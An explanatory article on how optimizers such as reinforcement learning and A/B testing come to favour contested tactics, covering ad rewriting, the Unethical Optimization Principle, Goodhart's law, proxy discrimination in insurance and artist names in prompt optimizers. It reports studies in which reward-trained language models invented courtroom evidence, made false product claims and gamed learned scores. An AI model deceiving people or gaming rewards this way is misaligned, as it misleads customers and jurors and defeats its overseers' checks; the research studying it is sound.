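# Automated Optimizers That Find Ethically or Legally Contested Shortcuts

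## What counts as a contested shortcut

An optimizer is any automated procedure that searches for outputs or behaviour with a higher score. Companies use optimizers to write advertisements, set prices, rank posts and train chatbots. Sometimes an optimizer settles on a contested shortcut, which is a tactic that its designers never asked for and that people dispute on ethical or legal grounds, such as lying to shoppers or favouring one race in pictures. To recognize one, a reader needs to know where scores come from and how optimizers use them.

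### A program that rewrites advertisements

Suppose a furniture shop subscribes to a program that rewrites advertisements. The owner types in "Oak desks, 20% off this week", the program offers several variants, and the owner picks some to run. The program's engineers want variants that people click on, but they cannot test every variant on thousands of people first. So they train a model on past advertisements to predict the click rate of a new one. The prediction is a learned score, which is a number produced by a model trained on human ratings, choices or clicks and used as a proxy for what people want. When the engineers use this score to train the rewriting program, the model that produces it is called a reward model.

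Meta runs a real program of this kind on Facebook. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they built its reward model from about 7 million pairs of advertisements that differed only in their text. The model gives each text a number r, and training adjusts the numbers until they fit the record of which text in each pair won more clicks per view, under the rule

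probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning. On pairs held back from training, the finished model picked the winner about 57% of the time, not much better than chance.

The rewriting program learns in two stages. In the imitation stage, also called supervised fine-tuning, it trains on examples of good rewrites and learns to produce similar ones. Contractors and a larger language model wrote Meta's examples, following instructions such as "paraphrase and shorten". In the reinforcement learning stage, the program writes variants, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring variants more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody supplies right answers in this stage. Although Meta's reward model was weak, the version with reinforcement learning raised the click rate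 by 6.7% over the version with imitation alone, from roughly 3.1% of views to 3.3%, in a ten-week randomized trial with 34,849 advertisers.

Cruder procedures also count as optimizers. Examples include writing a hundred variants and keeping the one with the highest score, and genetic search, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates.

A reward model makes mistakes, and an optimizer with no other restraint will drift towards the texts that the model overrates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual remedy. Engineers freeze a copy of the program, often as it stood after the imitation stage, and call it the reference. They then maximize, on average over the texts the program writes,

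r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

Here x is the owner's original text, y is a variant, π is the probability that the program now produces y, π_ref is the probability that the reference produces it, and β sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the KL penalty its name. Another textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes the penalty as keeping the program close to the style of a model that the engineers already like.

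Suppose the reference writes "Only 2 left!" in 1% of variants and the program now writes it in 20%. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 points. If the phrase adds half a point to the score, the net gain is still 0.2 points. The penalty depends only on how much more common the phrase has become, so it is the same whether the shop has two desks left or four hundred.

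### Three conditions

If the warehouse holds four hundred desks, the program's new habit meets the three conditions for a contested shortcut: the score contains no term for it, optimization makes it more common, and people dispute it on ethical or legal grounds.

All three conditions matter. If the engineers had added a bonus for urgent wording, the urgency would be intended. If the phrase had appeared in 1% of variants both before and after training, the optimizer would not have caused it. And if training had only made the sentences shorter, no one would object.

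People may object more to some uses of a tactic than to others. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to write sales pitches, including one for a watch case. Before training, the pitch didn't mention the case's material. After training, one version advertised "high-quality materials", which is vague enough to argue about. Another advertised soft, flexible silicone, which the product description never mentioned. El and Zou think a claim like that could violate the US ban on deceptive trade practices.

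The conditions leave out whether the machine meant to deceive anyone, because its intent makes no difference to the person being misled. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to play the prosecutor in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The models were rewarded for increasing a juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted, with another language model playing the juror. The trained prosecutors invented evidence. When the researchers later asked them whether the invented facts were true, they sometimes correctly said the facts were false and sometimes accepted them as genuine.

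### Why an extra arm is a different problem

Most failures of learned scores are not contested. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on several popular image scores. It produced high-scoring images with duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged into a bear's head. This is usually called reward hacking, which they define as optimizing an imperfect stand-in until the true goal suffers. They also assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one defective one. On a score built to predict human preference, the clean image rated higher in 108 pairs, about as often as expected by chance. On an aesthetics score, it rated higher in only 84.

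Everyone who looks at the picture with the extra arm agrees that its score is wrong, so the engineers can start fixing it. Jiang and colleagues found a similar problem in advertising. After enough reinforcement learning, the reward score kept rising while the text became irrelevant or repetitive, so they used a second reward model and human raters to help choose which saved version of the program to release. *RELATE* (2026) describes another system for writing advertisements, which includes a reward for variety because such models tend to overuse a few high-scoring phrases.

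"Only 2 left!" is a harder shortcut to catch, because people may really click on it, as the score predicted. If they do, the program will pass an engineer's check of whether real customers respond.

Something close to this happened in El and Zou's study. They trained their models on the choices of simulated shoppers, then showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one from a trained model and one from the same model before training. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The share of that model's descriptions that misrepresented the product rose after training from 2.28% to 2.60%. The rise is small, and because people judged whole descriptions, we can't tell whether the false claims persuaded them. But a company that tested only for buyers' preference would have approved the model.

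Wei and colleagues come closer to linking tactics with reward. They labelled 8,800 transcripts for 42 persuasion tactics and measured how strongly each tactic correlated with the juror's final belief, adjusting for the case and the prompt. Misrepresentation, coercive urging and false information had some of the strongest correlations, as did logical appeals. These are only correlations, and the juror is a machine, but they suggest that rewarding an optimizer for the juror's belief gives it no reason to prefer honest tactics to dishonest ones.

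### Discovered, inherited or instructed

A tactic is discovered if the optimizer found it during optimization, inherited if the program copied it from example data, and instructed if a person asked for it. The furniture shop's false scarcity might have any of these origins. To find out which, an investigator would compare the program's output before and after reinforcement learning, read the rewrites it trained on in the imitation stage, and look at what the engineers and the owner told it to do.

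The before-and-after comparison is the most informative of these when it is available. In Wei and colleagues' courtroom, with a juror who started out sceptical, the models invented about one piece of evidence per case before training and more than six after 100 training steps. The cases and the reward stayed the same throughout, so the optimizer caused the increase, though the models already had the habit. In practice, "discovering" a shortcut will often mean that the optimizer takes something the model does occasionally and makes it routine.

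Optimization does not always make behaviour worse. El and Zou found that misrepresentation, disinformation and similar behaviour mostly increased after training, even though they had instructed the models to stay truthful, so the instructions cannot have caused the increase. But for one of their two models, disinformation in social media posts fell from 7.78% of posts to between 5.5% and 6.7%, depending on the training method. An investigator who assumes that training made a model worse, without comparing its behaviour before and after, will sometimes be wrong.

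Inheritance can be studied in models that have no sales score to raise. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, asked four such language models for ordinary parts of a shopping website, such as a cart or a sign-up form. When the prompt named no one's interests, people with a background in interaction design found at least one deceptive feature in 52.5% of the results. Copying from existing websites is the obvious explanation, but an imperfect one. Visual steering and hidden information made up 63.2% of the models' deceptive features, against 5.6% in an earlier survey of shopping sites designed by people, where social pressure dominated. Some of that gap may come from comparing isolated components with whole sites. The models had also gone through reinforcement learning on other scores, so their habits may not all come from examples.

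When Chen and colleagues added business rules such as "maximize conversion rate" to the prompt, the figure rose to 68.3%. None of these rules was an instruction to deceive. They set a goal, which seems to have drawn out a tendency the models already had. The furniture shop's owner would likewise be setting a goal without requesting deception by typing "get me more clicks".

### Rediscovery, and the case of A/B testing

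The contested tactics that optimizers find are rarely new, and most are better described as rediscoveries. Shopkeepers lied about their stock long before anyone could predict click rates, and human users were adding living artists' names to image requests before prompt optimizers did.

The clearest precedent is A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a web page to random groups of visitors and keeps the version that scores best. This process is an optimizer that includes people, because designers propose the versions and visitors' behaviour determines which one the company keeps. A/B testing did much to spread dark patterns, which are interfaces that deceive, pressure or wear down users so that they make decisions they might not otherwise make.

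The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, pointed out in 2022 that direct-mail sellers and ordinary shops had used pre-checked boxes and confusing cancellation policies for years, and that online companies could now experiment to find the versions that work best. Psychologists had also found general principles, such as people's tendency to decide hastily under time pressure. A designer can't work out from that principle whether a fake countdown should start at five minutes or fifteen, but can find out with an A/B test, which takes a few lines of code.

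A team can produce a deceptive page without intending to. Suppose designers test a smaller "Sponsored" label on paid search results. Fewer people notice that the results are advertisements, more people click, and a team that watches only the click rate will keep the change. Google once changed its labels in a way that made advertisements hard to tell from ordinary results, and reversed course after a backlash.

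People still disagree about which tactics are acceptable. Few object to a price of $9.99, but the European Union's Digital Services Act forbids interfaces that deceive or unduly nudge users. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's case over how it enrolled customers in Prime and the process it made them follow to cancel. The agency said these practices affected 35 million consumers.

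### Not intended is not the same as not foreseeable

Neither the shop's owner nor the engineers intended to lie about the desks, but they may still have been able to foresee the lie. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes a drug does not intend its side effects, but knows about them and weighs them against the cure.

The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1936 about "unanticipated" consequences. Later writers, including Merton himself, began to say "unintended" instead, which blurred the two ideas. In *Unintended by Design*, Parvin and Pollock (2020) argue that people use the phrase "unintended consequences" to dismiss ethical and political concerns. In *Unintended Consequences*, a summary of the argument, Parvin objects that this lets designers treat perfectly predictable harm as outside their concern.

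That complaint is hard to answer when an optimizer rediscovers a known trick. Anyone who had worked in advertising could have listed false scarcity before training began. But such lists can be incomplete. Chen and colleagues started with a catalogue that merged 11 academic and regulatory sources, and they still had to add an entry, "no way back", for 31 components that left users unable to undo a step, such as a shopping cart with no way to remove an item. A careful designer might have predicted even that. Foreseeability is a matter of degree and depends partly on how hard anyone looked. It is a separate question whether a harm that nobody intended can leave a responsibility gap, where no one meets the usual conditions for blame.

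### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can establish the assumptions under which a search for high scores must favour contested tactics, but not whether a particular product meets them. Experiments can show that the optimizer caused a change, because researchers hold everything else fixed, but only for the models and scores they tested. Simulations let researchers study how sellers and customers respond to one another at a scale nobody could arrange in a real market. The results depend on how realistic the simulated people are, and El and Zou's check with real buyers covered one model in one of their three settings. Only observing deployed systems can show what happens to actual users and how often. Such observation seldom reveals where a tactic came from, because outsiders rarely see the example data, the instructions or the unoptimized version of the program.

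## Theory: why searching for high scores favours contested tactics

Suppose that 5% of the texts the furniture shop's program could choose would get the shop into trouble. A program that chose at random would pick one of them 5% of the time, but one that chooses the highest-scoring text may do so far more often, even if the troublesome texts score only slightly better than the rest. Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020), in *An unethical optimization principle*, calculated how much more often. Their mathematics is sound, but they assume something about profit that is often untrue.

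### The Unethical Optimization Principle

Beale and colleagues had insurance pricing in mind. In 2018 a British newspaper reported that several motor insurers quoted appreciably higher premiums for a fictitious "Mohammed Smith" than for a "John Smith" whose other details were identical. In their model, a strategy is a complete rule for turning a customer's details into a quote. An optimizer looks through a large set of strategies for the one with the highest apparent return, A. The company eventually earns the true return, T, which may be lower, because customers, courts or regulators can impose a penalty, C, once they learn what the company did. An error term, Q, covers every other misjudgement:

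T = A − C + Q.

All returns are adjusted for risk. A strategy counts as unethical if it carries a risk of penalty (C > 0), and the optimizer cannot observe C. This definition is narrower than "contested", because a tactic that wrongs people who never find out or cannot retaliate counts as ethical in this model.

Let η be the share of available strategies that are unethical, and p_U the probability that the optimizer's choice is unethical. Beale and colleagues compare the two with an odds ratio, written as a capital upsilon:

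Υ = [p_U / (1 − p_U)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)].

When Υ is 1, the optimizer is no more likely to choose an unethical strategy than a random pick would be. When Υ is 10, it has a 35% chance of choosing one if 5% of the available strategies are unethical, and a 9% chance if 1% are.

Rearranging the first equation as A = (T − Q) + C shows why Υ should be above 1. Beale and colleagues assume that T − Q has the same distribution among ethical and unethical strategies. Unethical strategies therefore look better on average by Δ, the average penalty. Because penalties vary between strategies, the apparent returns of unethical strategies should usually also be more spread out, by a factor of 1 + γ.

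### Why a small advantage grows at the top

A modest difference between two groups becomes a large one among their extreme members. Suppose the scores of ethical strategies follow a standard Gaussian (bell curve), and the scores of unethical ones follow the same curve shifted half a point higher. An unethical strategy is then about twice as likely as an ethical one to score above 1, 4.6 times as likely to score above 3, and nearly 12 times as likely to score above 5. The best of ten strategies will typically score around 1.5 and the best of a million nearly 5, so a wider search picks its winner from a range where unethical strategies are more overrepresented. With Gaussian returns, if either Δ or γ is positive, Υ grows without limit as the search widens, and p_U approaches 100% however small η is.

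Extra spread in scores is the more powerful advantage. Contested tactics might usually backfire, scoring half a point lower on average than ordinary tactics, but with a spread 50% wider. Both kinds would then be equally likely to score above 1, but the contested kind would be 43 times as likely to score above 4. A sales tactic that annoys most customers can therefore still produce the highest score if it occasionally works very well.

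Fat-tailed returns, in which extreme values are much more common, behave differently. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding a high value x is x^(−ν), where a smaller ν means a fatter tail. Stretching the returns by 1 + γ multiplies this chance by (1 + γ)^ν at every height, so searching further up the tail does not keep adding to the advantage, and

Υ → (1 + γ)^ν.

Δ no longer appears because half a point hardly matters when the best score is in the hundreds. With ν = 7 and γ = 0.5, Υ is about 17, so a 5% share of unethical strategies gives a 47% chance of choosing one. Lowering γ to 0.05 reduces that chance to 7%. Exponential returns are an intermediate case, in which a higher mean alone gives a finite Υ but any extra spread makes it infinite.

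Real searches cover a finite number of strategies. In a preprint with the same title, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019) simulated sets of 10,000 strategies, 10% of them unethical, and recorded how often an unethical one ranked first.

| Advantage of unethical strategies | Gaussian returns | Fat-tailed returns (Student's t, ν = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Mean higher by 0.5 | 41% | 20% |
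| Spread 20% wider | 54% | 34% |
| Both | 87% | 50% |

For fat-tailed returns with only a higher mean, the limiting formula gives 10% but the simulation gives 20%, so 10,000 strategies are too few for the formula to be reasonably accurate in this case.

### Estimating how many strategies are unethical

Nobody at a regulator has time to read 10,000 pricing rules. Beale and colleagues suggest ranking a sample of strategies by apparent return and having people inspect only the top k. If a fraction p̂ of those turn out to be unethical, the estimated share in the whole set is

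η̂ = p̂ / [(1 − p̂)Υ + p̂].

If inspectors judge 70 of the top 200 strategies unethical and Υ is 10, the estimate is about 5%.

The formula can underestimate η because Υ describes the single winner, while p̂ describes the top 200, where unethical strategies are less concentrated. In the Gaussian simulation with both advantages, an unethical strategy won 87% of the time, but unethical strategies made up only 39% of the top 200. The true Υ was about 59. With a p̂ of 39% and this Υ, the formula gives an η of about 1%, when the real share was 10%. The inspector also needs to know Υ, which depends on Δ and γ, and has to sort a further sample by hand to estimate those. The preprint contains a better method of estimating p_U, which fits separate curves to the ethical and unethical returns in the top k. Its estimates averaged 90% when the true value was 87%, though individual estimates could vary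 a great deal.

Beale and colleagues advise against relying heavily on the precision of such numbers, but the ranking is useful even without them. In the same simulation, an inspector who started at the top of the ranking would have found unethical strategies about four times as often as one who read at random.

### Do unethical strategies really look better?

The argument so far depends on Δ or γ being positive, and the reason Beale and colleagues give for that is weak. They assume that T − Q has the same distribution in both groups. Suppose a regulator doubles its fines. The true returns of unethical strategies fall, but their apparent returns stay the same because the optimizer can't see fines. For T − Q to keep the same distribution in both groups, those apparent returns would have to rise with the fines. The assumption can therefore hold at one level of fines but not at every level.

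An optimizer selects tactics by how much they earn before anyone objects. The later penalty will match that amount if, for instance, courts make companies hand back their gains and do nothing more, but it won't match when the tactic earns nothing. An insurer that overcharges drivers called Mohammed, when they make no more claims than anyone else and compare prices just as carefully, will lose good customers to its rivals. An optimizer with accurate data would avoid that strategy, and Υ would be below 1. A large penalty also doesn't prove that the conduct looked profitable beforehand. Beale and colleagues cite more than $276 billion in penalties on banks for misconduct, but that figure measures what the conduct cost the banks afterwards.

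A better argument for a positive Δ is that people seldom bother to forbid conduct that nobody gains from. For example, there are rules against false scarcity because it increases sales, but no rule against shops insulting customers at random, because few shops want to. So the tactics that people dispute probably include a disproportionate share of profitable ones. This is a reason to expect an advantage in selling and pricing, but it doesn't tell us how large Δ is. Robert MacKay, who co-wrote the paper, gave a conditional version of the principle that is much easier to defend. He told Axios (*Rooting out AI bias*, 2020) that if something people will see as unethical brings an advantage, machine learning will quite probably find it.

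The model also holds η fixed as the search widens. If unethical strategies became rarer in larger sets, the limits could change. Beale and colleagues think this unrealistic, since someone could presumably adjust any ethical strategy slightly to make it more profitable and unethical. That is plausible for open-ended text, where one false sentence can improve almost any advertisement, but less so for a system that chooses from a list of approved offers, where η may be zero, in which case a longer search changes nothing. The value of η also depends on which strategies are counted. Most possible strings of words are gibberish, so for the furniture shop η should be measured only among texts that the program has a realistic chance of writing.

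The main results also assume that strategies' scores are independent, but a thousand rewordings of one advertisement would have related scores. In the preprint, Beale and colleagues illustrate this with a curve drawn through 1,001 random heights, spaced one unit apart. An optimizer could sample the curve at a million points, but high values are roughly independent only when they lie a unit or two apart, so the search has at most about a thousand independent chances to find one. Dependence between scores usually slows the growth of p_U. It could reverse the effect if the unethical strategies were all near-copies of one another, because they would then have few separate chances to get the highest score.

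Finally, the formulas assume that ethical and unethical returns have tails of the same type. If one group has a fatter tail, a long enough search will almost certainly select a strategy from that group.

### From random search to training

The optimizer in this model draws strategies at random and keeps the best, like a program that writes a hundred variants and runs the best one. Reinforcement learning changes an AI model's behaviour a little at a time. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes that process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

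A trait here can be anything measurable in an output, such as whether an advertisement contains "Only 2 left!". Suppose one training step multiplies the probability of each output by some factor ω. The average level of the trait then changes by

change in trait = Cov(ω, trait),

the covariance between the factor and the trait. If 10% of texts contain the phrase and the step makes those texts 1.2 times as likely, 12% will contain it afterwards. For traits that one can read off the output, the equation is true by definition and needs no premise about penalties or tails. The phrase may spread because it wins clicks, or merely because it tends to appear in texts that win clicks for other reasons. If the model never writes it, it cannot spread at all.

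Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included an answer that someone had supposedly suggested. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test, even though the reward had depended only on whether their own answers were correct. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, following them was no better than guessing among the four options, and the models did not learn to do it.

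Adding up the covariances reproduced the final change to within about 3 percentage points. But the calculation needs the model from both before and after each step, so it can only account for changes that have already happened. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

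### Goodhart's law

A much older argument starts from the gap between a score and the goal behind it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

In the regressional variant, the score is the goal plus some noise, so the highest scorers owe their position partly to luck. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will get tall players, but not the best ones. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this variant cannot be avoided. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that reason about a world they are part of, treats it as the easiest variant to beat. It recommends using Bayes' rule, which amounts to discounting a high score according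 to how unreliable it is. These positions are compatible, because a discount corrects the coach's expectations without making height a better measure. If all scores are equally noisy, discounting them leaves their order unchanged, so the furniture shop's program would still choose the same text. To push contested texts down the ranking, the engineers would have to give them a larger discount, which would require identifying them first.

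The extremal variant arises when optimization goes beyond the range in which anyone checked the score. For example, a model that learned to predict clicks from advertisements with one urgent phrase may be badly wrong about an advertisement with six. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

In the causal variant, acting on the measure breaks its connection with the goal. A teacher who alters the marks raises the average without teaching the students anything. Suppose shops used to write "Only 2 left!" mostly when it was true, about goods that were selling fast. The phrase would then predict interest partly because the goods were popular, and adding it to an unwanted desk would not make the desk popular.

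The adversarial variant involves another party with different aims. In the standard story, which may be a legend, the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Sellers who know that a marketplace ranks listings by predicted clicks have a similar reason to write listings that rank well.

Goodhart's law explains why scores and goals diverge, but not why the divergence should lead to contested conduct. It applies just as well to pictures with extra arms. Contested conduct can also occur when the score matches the goal, as when false claims of scarcity bring real clicks to a company that wants only clicks. The conflict is then between the company and its shoppers, whose interests are in neither the score nor the goal.

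Recent mathematical work asks when chasing a score harms the goal and when it is merely inefficient. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the answer depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the two. Their proof assumed that the discrepancy is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption. When the goal and the discrepancy are both Gaussian, and the goal varies more, selecting for ever higher scores keeps improving the goal, even though the correlation between goal and score among the selected cases shrinks to zero. Each extra point of score brings about

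(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

points of the goal, where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance. If a is twice b and the two are unrelated, that is two-thirds of a point. They call this outcome benign. With a fat-tailed discrepancy that tends to be large where the goal is small, they found the opposite: enough selection drives the goal down to its minimum. As *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out about this line of work, the proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

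This result and that of Beale and colleagues, for whom thin tails are the dangerous case, can both be true of the same search, though they seem to conflict. Suppose returns are Gaussian and every unethical strategy carries the same penalty. A long search will almost certainly select an unethical strategy. Leaving aside the error term, the company will be worse off than with the best ethical strategy by at most the penalty, and its true return will still grow as the search widens. The outcome is benign for the company's goal, but that goal reflects harm to customers only so far as someone makes the company pay for it.

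Whether one kind of optimization is safer than another can depend on how fat the tails of the score distribution are. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite an earlier proof that, when scores have fat tails, a KL penalty cannot rule out a model with an arbitrarily high score, a small penalty and a poor true result. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that writing n variants and keeping the best avoids the severe form of this failure if the tails are only moderately fat, because the score then grows very slowly with n. But Beale and colleagues analysed this same procedure, and it can still favour contested tactics even when it avoids the severe failure.

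Limiting optimization seems to help in theory. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximizing a proxy unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also proves a theorem called Goldilocks' Law, which states that even a proxy with very little information can improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough.

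### Forbidden attributes and their proxies

Beale and colleagues assume that forbidden conduct raises the score. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) give a reason why it sometimes must. If the law forbids an insurer from using a trait that predicts claims, any permitted data that carry information about the trait will improve the insurer's predictions. A model that learns to predict claims will therefore use such data as a proxy for the trait, whether or not anyone at the company knows it.

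Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination more strictly than unequal impact. A neutral-looking practice must harm a protected group disproportionately, and it must be useful to the company at least partly for that reason. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, genetic variants that raise the risk of certain cancers. The model would be using membership as a proxy for genetic risk but probably not for race, even if black customers paid more, because membership would predict claims just as well among people of the same race.

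They describe several routes by which a forbidden trait can become useful:

- The trait may cause the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease does, and visits to a support group's website carry information about who has it.
- The trait may stand in for a cause that is hard to measure. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and care is difficult to record.
- The trait may stand in for something measurable that the model happens to lack. If a job requires height and the model has no data on height, it may infer sex from what applicants watch on Netflix, because sex predicts height.

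Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination by AI "virtually inevitable" when no permitted data capture the trait's predictive power more directly, as in the Huntington's and driving examples. Removing the obvious proxies only leads the model to use less obvious ones.

The statistical mechanism is omitted-variable bias. Suppose drivers in a protected group each cost an insurer £600 a year and all other drivers cost £500. The group makes up 60% of drivers in the north of a city and 20% in the south, and location itself has no effect on claims. A model given only location will predict an average cost of £560 in the north and £520 in the south. The £40 difference comes entirely from group membership.

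*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a test for this, in which an auditor puts the forbidden attribute back into the regression and checks whether the other coefficients change. Here the £40 coefficient on location would fall to zero, but it would stay at £40 if it reflected only more dangerous roads in the north. The test requires data on the attribute, which the company may never have collected.

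Actuaries call £560 and £520 "unaware" premiums. A "discrimination-free" premium would instead average the £600 and £500, weighted by the group's share of all drivers. If the two areas have the same number of drivers, that share is 40% and everyone pays £540. Formal remedies can give different results. In an example in *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026), the discrimination-insensitive premium rises with a customer's riskiness until it exceeds the best estimate for men, the riskier group.

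"Inevitable" is too strong a word for many real models, because the permitted data must contain a trace of the trait and the model must have enough records and flexibility to pick it up. A model cannot infer a gene from shopping or viewing records if the gene is unrelated to what people buy or watch. More data supply more proxies, as Prince and Schwarcz stress, but they can also supply the real cause. Prince and Schwarcz acknowledge that an insurer with sensors in its customers' cars can measure sudden braking, and then has less use for guesses about sex.

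Prince and Schwarcz also concede that one trait can be useful in several ways at once, which makes proxy discrimination very hard to identify in practice. Their example is insurers' use of credit scores. Low scores predict more claims, but poorer and minority customers have lower scores on average, so critics have long suspected that the scores act as a proxy for income or race. Prince and Schwarcz consider this plausible, but they report that much of the available evidence supports a different explanation, that people who are careful with money also drive carefully.

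## Experiments with prompt optimizers: artist names

A text-to-image model draws a picture from a written description, called a prompt. By 2022, users of Stable Diffusion, a popular model, were adding phrases such as "highly detailed" or the name of an admired illustrator to get better-looking pictures. Researchers then built optimizers that add such phrases automatically. Several of these add the names of living artists to prompts that mention no artist. The published descriptions of their methods show where the names probably came from, and in most cases the optimizer did not find them by itself.

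### Promptist

*Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (Hao, Chi and colleagues, 2022) describes Promptist, a Microsoft Research program that rewrites prompts for Stable Diffusion. Promptist is a version of GPT-2, a small language model, trained in the same two stages that Meta later used for advertisements.

For the imitation stage, the researchers collected 90,000 prompts from Lexica, a website that shows images with the prompts used to generate them. Most had a subject followed by a string of modifiers, as in "dieselpunk blue wolf with fuzzy tail, concept art, dramatic, fantasy, pixiv". To make plain versions of these prompts, they cut off the modifiers, removed or shuffled some of them, or had another language model rephrase the text. This gave 360,000 pairs, from which GPT-2 learned to turn the plain version into the full one. Most of the Lexica prompts named at least one artist,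 so GPT-2 was in effect trained to add artists' names to prompts that lacked them.

In the reinforcement learning stage, Promptist rewrote plain descriptions, Stable Diffusion drew three pictures from each result, and two learned scores rated the pictures. If x is the user's prompt and y the rewritten one, the reward is

[A(y) − A(x)] + min(20 · S(x, y) − 5.6, 0) − η · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

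A is the average aesthetic score of the pictures drawn from a prompt, according to a model trained on human ratings of images. S is how well the pictures drawn from y match the user's original words, as scored by CLIP, a model that compares text with images. The second term is zero when S is 0.28 or higher, so a closer match doesn't increase the reward further. If S falls to 0.26, the reward drops by 0.4 points. The last term is the KL penalty, with η set to 0.2 and the model from the end of the imitation stage as the reference.

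Nothing in the formula refers to artists, but when a user asks for "A rabbit is wearing a space suit", Promptist adds "digital Art, Greg rutkowski, Trending cinematographic artstation". Greg Rutkowski is a living Polish painter of fantasy scenes, and ArtStation is a website where professional illustrators show their work. The other three examples that Hao and colleagues print with it mention ArtStation but no artist.

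The tests of Promptist used prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts. Pictures from the plain requests had an average aesthetic score of 5.47, and pictures from the users' own engineered prompts averaged 5.87. Pictures from Promptist's prompts averaged 6.15 after imitation training and 6.26 after reinforcement learning. Three human raters also generally preferred the pictures from Promptist's prompts to those from the plain requests.

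### Prompt Auto-Editing

*Dynamic Prompt Optimizing for Text-to-Image Generation*, by Mo, Zhang and colleagues, was presented at the 2024 CVPR computer vision conference. It introduced Prompt Auto-Editing, which gives the optimizer finer control over the phrases it adds to a prompt. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Prompt Auto-Editing gives each added phrase a weight and chooses whether the phrase applies during the first half of the steps, the second half or all of them.

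Mo and colleagues took prompts from Lexica and DiffusionDB, split each at its first comma, and treated the rest as modifiers. They kept a prompt only if its modifiers raised the aesthetic score without making the picture much less relevant, which left about 450,000 prompts. They trained a larger version of GPT-2 to imitate these prompts, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for aesthetics, relevance and PickScore, a learned score based on people's choices between pictures.

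When Mo and colleagues ran the finished model on 3,500 prompts, "WLOP", the pseudonym of a digital painter, was among its 15 most frequent additions. The model added four artists' names to a prompt for a portrait of a woman's face: WLOP, Artgerm, Greg Rutkowski and Alphonse Mucha, who died in 1939. The other three examples printed with it also name artists. Mo and colleagues list among their "insightful findings" that artist names improve the artistic quality of pictures while preserving their meaning. They present this as useful for creative work and raise no ethical question about it.

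### Discovered or inherited?

The artist names more likely come from the example data than from the reinforcement learning that trained the language model to raise an aesthetic score. In both systems, the example data already contained names, and the imitation stage trained the model to reproduce them.

Most of the improvement also came before reinforcement learning began. On DiffusionDB, Promptist's aesthetic score rose 0.68 points from imitation and 0.11 from reinforcement learning. In a comparison by Mo and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the aesthetic score of Prompt Auto-Editing from 6.03 to 6.07, and some of that gain may have come from the weights and timings instead of the words. Reinforcement learning contributed a larger share on text unlike the example data. When Hao and colleagues gave Promptist ordinary photo captions, the combined aesthetic and relevance score rose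 0.48 points, of which 0.20 came from reinforcement learning.

The KL penalty also made it hard for Promptist to adopt a tactic that was rare after imitation. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, give the formula for the policy that best balances a reward r against such a penalty:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / η ).

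With the penalty weight η at 0.2, an extra half-point of reward makes a prompt about 12 times as likely relative to the others. If an artist's name adds half a point and the model after imitation writes it in one prompt in a million, the best policy would write it in about 12 in a million. But if the model already names artists in 30% of its prompts and doing so adds only a tenth of a point, the best policy would name them in 41%. The penalty therefore keeps rare tactics rare while allowing common ones to spread. Prompt Auto-Editing used a weight of 0.02, a tenth of Promptist's, so the penalty accounts for less of its behavior.

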